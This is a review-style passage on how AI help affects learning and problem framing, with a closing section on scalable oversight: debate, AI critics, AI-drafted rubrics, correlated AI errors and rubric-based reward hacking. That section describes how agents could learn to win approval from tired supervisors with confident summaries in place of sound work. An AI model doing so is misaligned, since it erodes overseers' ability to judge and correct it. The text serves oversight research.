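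If the elevator owner gives an LLM a complete engineer's report and asks why the elevators are slow, her task resembles the one in Argentina. Most of the answers will probably be reasonable, and she needs little skill to use them. If she asks what to do about her unhappy tenants, her position is closer to that of the Kenyan entrepreneurs. Many suggestions will sound sensible, but few will suit her building, and the LLM may not have enough information about it to identify them. Most problem framing resembles this second case, so AI seems more likely to widen the gap between more and less skilled users. A model with more information about her situation would be less likely to do so, because more of its suggestions would be good.

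In the Bocconi trial, ChatGPT made novices' answers more like those of experts who wrote without it. The trial doesn't settle whether the user's skill changes the result, because the experts might also have improved with ChatGPT.

The skill needed to benefit from AI may differ from the skill needed to do the task without it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with an LLM or with traditional resources. How well people could draw out, filter and check the LLM's answers predicted who gained from using it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at working with the answers in this way gained little or did worse. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the spread in results, so some of the disadvantage seems correctable.

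Nobody has run the matching experiment for problem framing. It would teach some people to filter frames, perhaps in a short lesson on how to tell a reworded problem from a reframed one, and a means objective from a fundamental one. Half of the trained people and half of the untrained people would then frame a problem of their own with an LLM, and the rest would do so without one. If the training helped more with the LLM than without it, the skill would complement AI. If it helped only without the LLM, AI would have replaced the skill.

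## What people can do after the AI is taken away

Strictly speaking, AI assistance erodes a skill only if it leaves people less able to use that skill without AI. In several randomised experiments on fractions, reading, programming and school mathematics, people who practised with AI did worse on a test without it than people who practised alone. No experiment has yet tested how well people frame a new problem without AI after framing others with it, so conclusions about framing are inferred from these other skills.

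### Less learning or lost skill

The conclusion from such a test depends on the comparison group. Suppose everyone starts a month of practice at 50 points out of 100 on a test of problem framing. People who practise alone reach 65, people who practise with an LLM reach 57, and people who don't practise stay at 50. The LLM users improved by 8 points less than people who practised alone, but by 7 points more than people who didn't practise. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, recommends including both comparison groups when testing AI tools for fact-checking. He adds that unless the test comes after a delay and uses new items, researchers may mistake a passing state of mind or a remembered answer for a skill.

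The 2026 review *When AI performs, what remains?* distinguishes "never-skilling", the failure to acquire a skill, from "deskilling", the loss of a skill someone already had. Most of the randomised experiments are about never-skilling. In one described in the review, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn a new programming library, some with AI help and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with AI help scored about 50% and those without it about 67%. This is never-skilling because the developers with AI help learned less about the new library but didn't lose skills they already had.

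Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why people may do worse once the AI is taken away. They may get less practice, because the AI does the steps they would have learned from. They may become less persistent, because work feels slow and hard after a run of instant answers. Because they never find out what they can do alone, they may also misjudge their competence and see no reason to practise.

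### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. They removed it without warning for the last three problems, which served as the test. Everyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on the answers.

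The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. The third gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. They had AI for five questions and then answered three without it.

| Results on the three test problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
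| Solved, comparison group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, comparison group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably much too large. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, because people who were bad at fractions could pass with the AI's answers. If the two groups started out equally able, the AI group kept about 44 people who would have been dropped without the AI's help. By a rough calculation, they could account for the whole gap if they solved almost none of the test problems.

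Liu and colleagues fixed this flaw in their second experiment by screening people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost a form of help. The gap fell to 6 points. It was 7 points among people who had solved all three screening problems, so differences in ability don't seem to explain the remaining gap.

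Skipped problems counted as unsolved. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving, so lower persistence could explain up to about half of the gap. But people had little reason to persist. They had been getting answers from the AI until immediately before the test, and they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty. *When AI performs, what remains?* also warns that a drop measured straight after AI is withdrawn may reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem, which would have favoured people who had worked it out themselves.

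In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change in share solved since screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Comparison group | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

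People who asked for answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, which had no AI. This fits the idea that AI does harm by replacing practice, but people chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the AI (third row) practised unaided, as the comparison group did, yet their solve rate on the test was 12 points higher. They were probably more motivated, and those who asked for answers were probably less so. The 11-point fall doesn't mean that anyone forgot how to do fractions, since the test was harder than the screening problems.

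Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder and they turn to AI again. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't learn what they are capable of. Their experiments tested neither explanation, and the researchers don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Putting a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help with puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They analysed results from 124 people, who worked alone for about eight minutes, then under one of three conditions for 20 minutes, then alone again for about eight minutes. Each solved puzzle earned a point, which was worth money. In two conditions, people could pay to see the correct position of one randomly chosen object,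 at 0.10 points in one and 0.18 in the other. The third group had no help. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and gave no explanations.

The price of help was random, so differences between the three groups can show its effect. From the first phase to the last, people without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. The practice explanation predicts this order. However, the difference between cheap help and no help is significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided p < 0.10). People also asked for help more often when it was cheap (6.7 requests on average, against 3.3 when it was expensive), but this difference is significant only by the same standard.

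In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower. It took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no help and 87 for the group that had expensive help. This is the clearest of the randomised results. It suggests that a small price for help can preserve much of the benefit of practice, but each group had only about 40 people, so the study needs repeating.

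Wu and colleagues assumed that each person has a hidden level of ability that makes answers both more accurate and faster. They estimated it from the first phase and again from the last, then looked for what predicted the change. Their main conclusion, which rests only on correlational evidence, is that the best predictor was the share of time in the middle phase that a person spent on each puzzle before asking for help. One more minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times at the end. The number of requests did not predict the change. By this account, someone who thinks for four minutes and then asks three times learns more than someone who asks once at the start.

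But the people who thought first chose to do so, and they may simply have enjoyed puzzles. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to twice the central value. An experimenter could test the idea by locking the help button for a random length of time on each puzzle.

Wu and colleagues also used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last. The predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who had not. A manager who judges staff by work they did with AI would probably overestimate what they can do without it, and the staff might too.

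### Guardrails in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Students were given one of two tutors based on GPT-4, or no AI. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had guardrails, which were instructions meant to protect learning. The working version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with or without an AI tutor, and everyone then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

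| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tutor | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with guardrails | 127% higher | no detectable difference |

The 17% drop is about 5 points out of 100, from an average of 32. The exam counted towards students' grades, so lack of motivation is less likely to explain this drop than the results of the experiments with online volunteers. This makes the result better evidence that AI can harm learning by replacing practice.

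Unlike the ordinary tutor, the one with guardrails gave hints without giving away the answer, and it had the teachers' correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. When the researchers sent the ordinary tutor the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time, so students might have done badly because it misled them. To check, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it was often wrong with problems on which it was usually right. Its reasoning errors, the most common kind, greatly lowered students' scores on practice problems but had little detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that students did badly mainly because they used the tutor as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate model without guardrails would not have prevented the harm.

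Students didn't notice the effect. Those with the ordinary tutor did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those whose tutor had guardrails thought they had done better when they had not.

Guardrails removed the harm in this experiment, but students still learned no more than they would have with a textbook. A larger trial found slightly more benefit. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 American middle-school students on a mathematics practice platform, some of whom also had AI support. After a mistake, students with AI needed fewer attempts to get back to a correct answer. On a test a week later, the results were most encouraging for students with AI who also had to master each step before moving on, but even their gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised.

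AI without guardrails can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such experiments, puts the immediate gain at 0.27 standard deviations, among 211 students. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gains lasted for those who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

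These results fit together if the effect depends on whether the AI takes over the part of the work that teaches the skill. Students in the Turkish school learned by solving problems, and the ordinary tutor solved them for the students. In the essay task, participants learned about the topic by reading, so handing over some of the writing left them more time to read. For the elevator owner, the instructive part of framing is presumably working out why her tenants complain and what she wants. An LLM that tidies up her notes would leave that work to her, while one that gives her three finished frames would do it for her.

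A guardrail for framing is harder to build than one for mathematics, because the teachers could give the tutor the right answer to lead students towards, but nobody has the right answer to what the owner should want. An assistant could still refuse to suggest a frame until she has written one, or ask questions as in the Five Whys experiment. But she could open another chatbot without that rule, which the Turkish students could not do because a teacher and another member of staff were watching. Because people can switch chatbots, Liu and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at users will be enough. They want developers to put people's long-term abilities ahead of their immediate satisfaction when building AI systems.

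### Effects over weeks, months and years

Most of the experiments lasted an hour or two. One exception is a randomised trial of 120 people by Barcaui (2025), which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises. Participants who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. This is the best evidence that the harm can last for more than a few minutes, though the trial tested recall of course material rather than problem framing.

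The longer studies are larger, but their researchers could not assign AI use at random. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began using AI, they got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. The researchers compared students who took up AI at different times. This comparison is valid only if early adopters' marks would have changed in the same way as everyone else's without AI, which may not be true if students turn to AI because they are falling behind.

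*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a commercial platform for learning mathematics. It compares problems that ChatGPT can easily answer with problems it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, over almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. *PAUSE* (2026) appears to summarise the same study, with 3.2 million interactions over ten years. Students began spending much less time on the problems that AI could answer, and later did worse on related questions under supervision. The change was concentrated in those problems, which a general decline in effort after the pandemic, for instance, would not explain.

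A four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), found a decline in a skill closer to judgement. People discussed news items with a chatbot and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot made them more accurate about the items they discussed, but their accuracy on new items straight after using it fell by nearly 8 percentage points a week. Trattner points out that the study had no group that worked without AI for the same four weeks, so boredom or harder items could have caused the fall.

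All of these studies concern students or people doing unfamiliar tasks. The main evidence that experts can lose a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy. According to Trattner, a study of several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors working without AI detected growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same period. Some studies find no harm. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people did better on a decision-making task with AI, and did neither better nor worse than others once it was gone.

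*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) adds little here because it surveys only 23 people from one German campus, with no comparison group and no test after taking AI away. The survey is the third wave of a longitudinal pilot. Its most striking figure is an 80.8-point gap, on a problem about maximising profit, between the share of ChatGPT users who believed its answer was correct (93.8%) and the share of all participants who solved the problem (13.0%). Elsewhere, the paper reports that 11 of the 23 (47.8%) solved it, which would reduce the gap to 46 points. Both figures compare the beliefs of ChatGPT users with the results of all participants, including those who didn't consult it.

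When asked how they approach a complex problem, nine of the 23 survey respondents said they think first, then search the internet, then consult ChatGPT, and then work further on the result. Only four said they start with ChatGPT. If the nine really do think first, they still get some practice at framing, but the survey relied on self-reports.

### The closest tests to framing

Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina comes closest to testing framing after AI use. Participants first diagnosed a business's problem and proposed a remedy, some with an AI assistant. They then had to work without AI when an imaginary boss, who had not read their email, asked them for the root cause. They also answered two multiple-choice questions about the material.

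On the follow-up task without AI, people who had used it earlier did no worse than the others. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the improvement came from the open question about the root cause. This suggests that people can delegate a diagnosis and still benefit afterwards. But the follow-up came immediately and was about the same business, so people could succeed by remembering what the assistant had told them. Cruces and colleagues therefore write that the gains "carry over" and do not call them learning.

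The gain is small, given that many participants had just read the right answer. AI had raised the less educated group's scores on the task itself by 1.24 standard deviations. Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task did about as well on it as those who spent less time, but they scored 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up. Participants chose how long to spend, so part of this difference may reflect existing differences between them, as with the people who ignored GPT-5.

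Essay writing also involves some framing, since the writer has to decide what the question is about. *PAUSE* describes an MIT Media Lab study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote unaided. The sample is small, and brain recordings don't measure how good the ideas are.

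Other studies address problem framing or a related skill but don't test it without AI. *Exploring Students' Perceptions of Using Generative AI-Assisted Problem Posing* (2026) trained physics students to write their own problems with AI, then asked their opinion of the method. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that could not give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that such a system can help students manage their own learning, but they call for longer follow-up. Managing learning is related to setting goals, but a student who manages her study time well may still be poor at deciding which problem to work on.

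### From solving to framing

AI's effect on framing ability probably depends partly on how much framing people still do. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports the argument that handing early idea generation to AI takes away practice in exploring, so that skill declines. Framing ability could instead improve if AI takes over the solving, which takes most of the time, because people could then work through many more problems and would have to frame each one.

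Suppose the elevator owner now frames two problems a week and spends the rest of her time solving them. With AI doing the solving, she gets through ten. If she frames all ten, she gets five times as much practice. If the AI frames eight, she gets as much as before, and if it frames nine, she gets half as much. So she could hand over most of the framing without losing practice, as long as she takes on more problems. If she spends the saved time on something else, she loses practice with each problem the AI frames.

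To improve at framing problems, a person also needs to learn from each attempt. In the fraction experiments, people saw the correct solution as soon as they made a mistake. A building owner who treats slow elevators as the problem and buys a motor may lose her tenants over the rent a year later, and may never connect the two. The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned even though they took an exam the same day. Someone whose framing is getting worse has no such exam, so she could rely on AI for years without noticing the decline.

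But slow feedback also means that she learned less from framing problems without AI. The Seagate executives had years of experience and still named only about a third of their company's objectives on average. If people learn so little about framing from ordinary practice, they have less to lose by giving it up. AI drafts could even speed up the feedback about what the owner herself wants, though she can't learn from them that the tenants care more about the rent.

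The findings on persistence are more worrying for framing, because nothing marks when a frame is finished. Some of the art students took up to 50 minutes to settle on an arrangement. People who give up on a fraction problem after ten minutes of instant answers from an AI might also accept the first frame that sounds reasonable, without feeling that they had given up. But this kind of persistence seems easy to restore. When Bond and colleagues warned students that their lists of objectives were probably incomplete, most found more. An AI system could give the same warning before it offers any suggestions.

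People who hope that AI will free us to practise framing also assume that we can learn to frame problems without solving them ourselves. Schön thought that people test a frame by acting on it. A building owner who spends a week getting quotes for a new lift motor may find out in the lobby that her tenants don't mind waiting when they have someone to talk to. If an AI agent collects the quotes in a minute, she has time to frame another problem that week, but she misses the conversation that would have shown her what was wrong with the first frame.

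## What this means for scalable oversight

If an LLM helps write the standard for checking AI work, an objective the LLM omits may be missing from both the work and the check. How much this matters depends mainly on whether whoever checks the work overlooks the same things as whoever specified it.

### Where a person sets the standard

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task. It proposes training the system on a reward model fitted to the user's feedback. In recursive reward modelling, the developer uses the same method to train assistants that help the user evaluate work too complex for her to judge alone. To judge new elevator software, for example, the owner might use one assistant to measure waiting times and another to look for faults. She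 sets the criterion both when she rates the software and when she rates the assistants, because her ratings teach them what to look for.

In slides from a talk, Leike (2019) says this approach assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. He sets aside questions such as when an agent should disobey, which he calls important but outside the technical problem of aligning one agent to one user.

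*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judge decides who is right. The judge does not have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the formal version in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the debaters take turns making arguments, and the judge decides whether these prove that the answer to question x is y. In theory, debate lets a judge who can solve only problems that a computer could solve quickly (the class P) settle every problem that a computer could solve with limited memory (PSPACE), which mathematicians believe is a far larger class. But someone has to choose x before the debate starts. In an experiment reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges estimated how likely each answer was to be the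 correct one "as specified by the question writer".

In AI-assisted critique, a simpler method, a second AI system lists the flaws in the work for a person to judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that such lists helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with them. In this method, the person applies her own standard when she decides what counts as a flaw, such as longer waits on the top floors.

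### The shared-omission argument

The worry about AI-assisted problem framing rests on four claims:

1. Oversight methods help people judge answers to a question that someone has already framed.
2. People increasingly frame that question with AI help.
3. AI help changes the frames people produce.
4. If the specifier and the judge overlook the same objective, nobody catches the omission.

If all four are true, oversight could get worse at protecting what people want even while people get better at judging answers.

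The claim that these methods only help people judge answers fits debate and critique fairly well, at least as researchers have tested them. It fits reward modelling less well, because a user who dislikes an outcome can rate it badly without saying why. Her rating may reflect an objective she never wrote down, and the reward model can learn from that rating. This works only if she notices the problem and the developer asks for her overall impression rather than a score against a written rubric. Debaters and critics could also challenge the question if the developer told them to. But the tests of debate provide little evidence about questions of value. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) notes that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently from tasks with objectively right answers.

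There is good evidence that AI helps write the rubrics developers use in training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that some rubrics come from people, some from LLMs and some from both together. One reason to use LLMs is the number of rubrics needed. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) needed a separate rubric for each of about 32,000 training prompts, and took them from a collection that LLMs had largely generated. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training agents to act safely, concluded that rubrics from GPT-5.1 were close enough to human-revised versions to use at scale. The human-revised versions were stricter, apparently because people had tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

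In the INSEAD trial, students who used an LLM to define a company's problem went on to list less strategic options, which supports the claim that AI help changes frames. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI-written criteria differ from human ones, using 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the answers, and AI judges then tried to pick the better answer with different rubrics or none. Guessing would be right half the time.

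| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and generating more rubrics for each task barely helped. In one case, a user asked for code that would translate every possible query from one database language to another. The experts' rubric required the answer to state that this was unrealistic and specify which queries it covered. The AI's rubric required specific programming libraries and treated "all cases" as a literal requirement. The AI judge therefore rated a program falsely described as handling every query above an honest partial solution.

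The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of answers likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. People also supplied the reference rubrics and the verdicts, which favours any standard that people share. And the study compared rubrics written by AI alone with those written by people alone, so it does not show what happens when a person edits an AI draft, which is the case the argument is about.

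### A rubric that omits an objective

To examine the remaining claim, that nobody catches a shared omission, suppose the elevator owner wants a coding agent to rewrite her control software and accepts a rubric that an LLM drafted. The rubric gives five points if the code passes its tests, two if the code is easy to read, and one for every second it cuts from the average wait. People on all ten floors, which are equally busy, now wait 40 seconds. The agent writes two readable programs that pass the tests.

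| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait on floors 1–8 | 25 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Wait on floors 9–10 | 70 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Average wait | 34 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Score | 13 | 11 |
| Score with five extra points if no floor waits longer than before | 13 | 16 |

Program A wins under the original rubric because it sacrifices an attribute the rubric omits. Training on these scores would teach the agent to write more programs like A.

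Oversight that stays within the rubric would not help. A critic might find a real bug in program A, but the agent would fix it and A would still win. In a debate about which program scores higher, an honest debater would argue for A and the judge would be right to agree. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant could correctly report that the average wait had fallen to 34 seconds. The owner would then approve a program she might have rejected if she had thought about the top floors.

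She would be more likely to catch the omission if the debate were about which program to install. The debater for program B could then win by pointing to the 70-second wait. An assistant that reported the wait for each floor could also alert her. The omission goes uncaught only if every check stays within the rubric or nobody who looks beyond it thinks of the top floors.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar difference between checks with and without the rubric. They trained a small model to answer medical questions, rewarding it for the weighted share of rubric criteria its answers met, as judged by a fairly accurate AI grader. Three leading models then compared the small model's answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the answers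 had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers did not confirm this explanation by changing the rubrics, and they ran each version of the training only once. The imbalance occurs in human-written rubrics as well as AI-written ones. In rubrics that doctors wrote for a medical benchmark, the corresponding shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

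This experiment supports the worry about incomplete rubrics, but it also shows that a judge can detect problems its rubric omits. The same three models detected the decline once they stopped using the rubric. They could do so because nearly everyone wants medical answers to be accurate and concise. But unless they were told, they could not have taken into account the elevator owner's promise to a dentist on the tenth floor that his patients would get quick service.

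An AI judge may also share the blind spots of the AI that drafted the rubric. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting study, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The errors of people and models seem to be less alike. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of a model, and 0.60 between the errors of two models.

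Suppose the specifier and the judge each overlook one objective in five. If their omissions are independent, they both miss the same 4% of objectives. If their omissions have correlation φ, that share is 0.04 + 0.16φ, which is about 11% for a correlation of 0.41 and 14% for 0.60. These correlations come from questions with known answers, so they may not apply to missing objectives, but they suggest that a person who has not seen the AI's draft is a better check on it than a second LLM.

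### Judging work after seeing the AI's answer

People may lose some of that independence when they judge with AI help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of how well people can judge an LLM's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the LLM chose the right one 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

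In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after questioning GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Half had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no detectable difference overall, though it seemed to help on questions the model got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Researchers call this open consultancy because the reasoning supports whichever answer the model chose. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. Those who received suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. The suggestions therefore didn't improve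 on consulting the model alone, perhaps because too few of them were useful. Experts thought only about 40% would be.

People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers offered about a third of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and also got 73% right, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had it. That group is too small to show that people do better alone, but it suggests that the AI help added little.

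Debate has done better in some experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Accuracy on related topics rose from 51% to 58%, but that difference was not significant.

Recchia's studies test judging, not specifying. The researchers supplied each question and both possible answers, so participants never had to notice that a question left something out. Reviewing an AI-drafted rubric is the part of a specifier's work most like this judging. If confirmation bias works the same way there, the elevator owner might check each line, find that it makes sense, and become more confident in the whole rubric without thinking of the top floors.

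Shi and colleagues found that AI help can make people's mistakes more like the AI's. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people working unaided were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. But on 12.7% of all items the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always picked the correct answer when they disagreed would have scored 78.0%.

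Other participants had AI help. Some chose from Sonnet's three best answers, which came with reasons, while others worked through a task that Gemini had divided into parts and partly completed. With either kind of help, accuracy on items the AI had got wrong was about 21%, compared with about 36% without help. Accuracy on items the AI had got right was 7 to 12 percentage points higher with help, so overall accuracy was nearly the same. Participants with help also recognised fewer unsafe plans. These are observational comparisons, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

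The researchers also tried to combine the human and AI answers automatically, but on average this was no better than using whichever source was more accurate. They suggest, but did not test, showing people evidence without the AI's verdict or asking for their own judgement before giving them any advice. They also want researchers to measure how often people correct the AI's mistakes, because overall accuracy can hide a fall in useful corrections.

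### How weak oversight feeds back into training

A careless approval can do lasting harm if a developer trains on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes how this could become a cycle without anyone intending it. People who supervise AI agents get tired of approving one request after another and stop reading closely. If the developer treats their approvals as signs of success, the system learns to produce whatever people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. In the paper's words, "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". People then scrutinise the next plan even less.

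Suppose an alert supervisor approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones, while a tired supervisor approves 95% of sound plans and 75% of flawed ones. Fixing a flaw then raises an agent's chance of approval by 70 percentage points with the alert supervisor but only 20 with the tired one. If a confident summary persuades the tired supervisor to approve 90% of flawed plans, the agent gains 15 points by writing the summary and only a further 5 by fixing the flaw. These numbers are invented, but training could come to reward presentation more than quality in this way.

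Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for parts of this cycle, including reports of approval fatigue and a finding that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. They do not report an experiment that tests the whole cycle. Researchers would have to train a model on approvals from tired supervisors, then test whether the new model made the next round of supervision worse.

The same thing could happen when people approve specifications. If a developer trains an LLM on whether users accept its draft rubrics, the drafts accepted most often will probably be short and close to what the user already said. A draft that asks the elevator owner whether she would accept longer waits on the top floors gives her more to think about, so she may be less likely to accept it unchanged. The LLM could then learn to leave out questions that would reveal a missing objective. This is speculation,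 but it relies only on the mechanism that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

### What specifiers can do about omissions

The elevator owner works alone, but a small team usually writes the principles for a widely used model. A developer can train that team and ask many people to read its drafts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations oversee AI systems in use in a similar way, by assigning the job to particular people, training them and dividing the work between several layers of staff. Extra people can also help a lot with specifications, as they did in the Swiss wastewater study.

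Extra readers help less if they all start from the same AI draft, as the calculation about merging separate lists showed. The organisation also has to keep objectives that only one person notices. In *RubricBench*, a senior reviewer combined two annotators' rubrics and kept only the criteria they agreed on. This removes eccentric criteria, but it would also remove a criterion about the top floors if only one annotator had thought of it.

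Several of the safeguards that Mitchell and colleagues propose for supervising agents could also work for specifiers. People could record their own view before they see the AI's, regularly do the work without AI, and take turns so that nobody reviews for too long. Whoever approves the work should not benefit from its approval. Organisations could also plant errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, for example by deleting an important criterion from a draft specification. However, people may dislike the extra effort, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

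Careful teamwork is practical for a set of principles that a developer revises a few times a year, but not for tens of thousands of separate rubrics or the prompts that millions of people write alone. AI will have to do much of the searching for omissions in those rubrics and prompts.

AI can already help find some weaknesses in the principles developers write for it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes one such search. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which principles conflict and gave them to 12 leading models. The models violated the principles 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Looking for disagreement is therefore an easy way to find principles that contradict each other or are too vague, but it works poorly for objectives that every model overlooks. The models may then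 agree, as the coding models often did in Richter and Papadakis's study. AI judges that compare outputs without the specification, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, can reveal some of these missing objectives, but mainly ones that most people share.

Specifications also don't have to be right the first time. The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes people who watch a system's results over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it when necessary. If the elevator owner installs program A, tenants on the ninth floor will probably complain within days, and she can add the missing line to her rubric. This kind of monitoring may be enough for mistakes that appear quickly and are easy to reverse.

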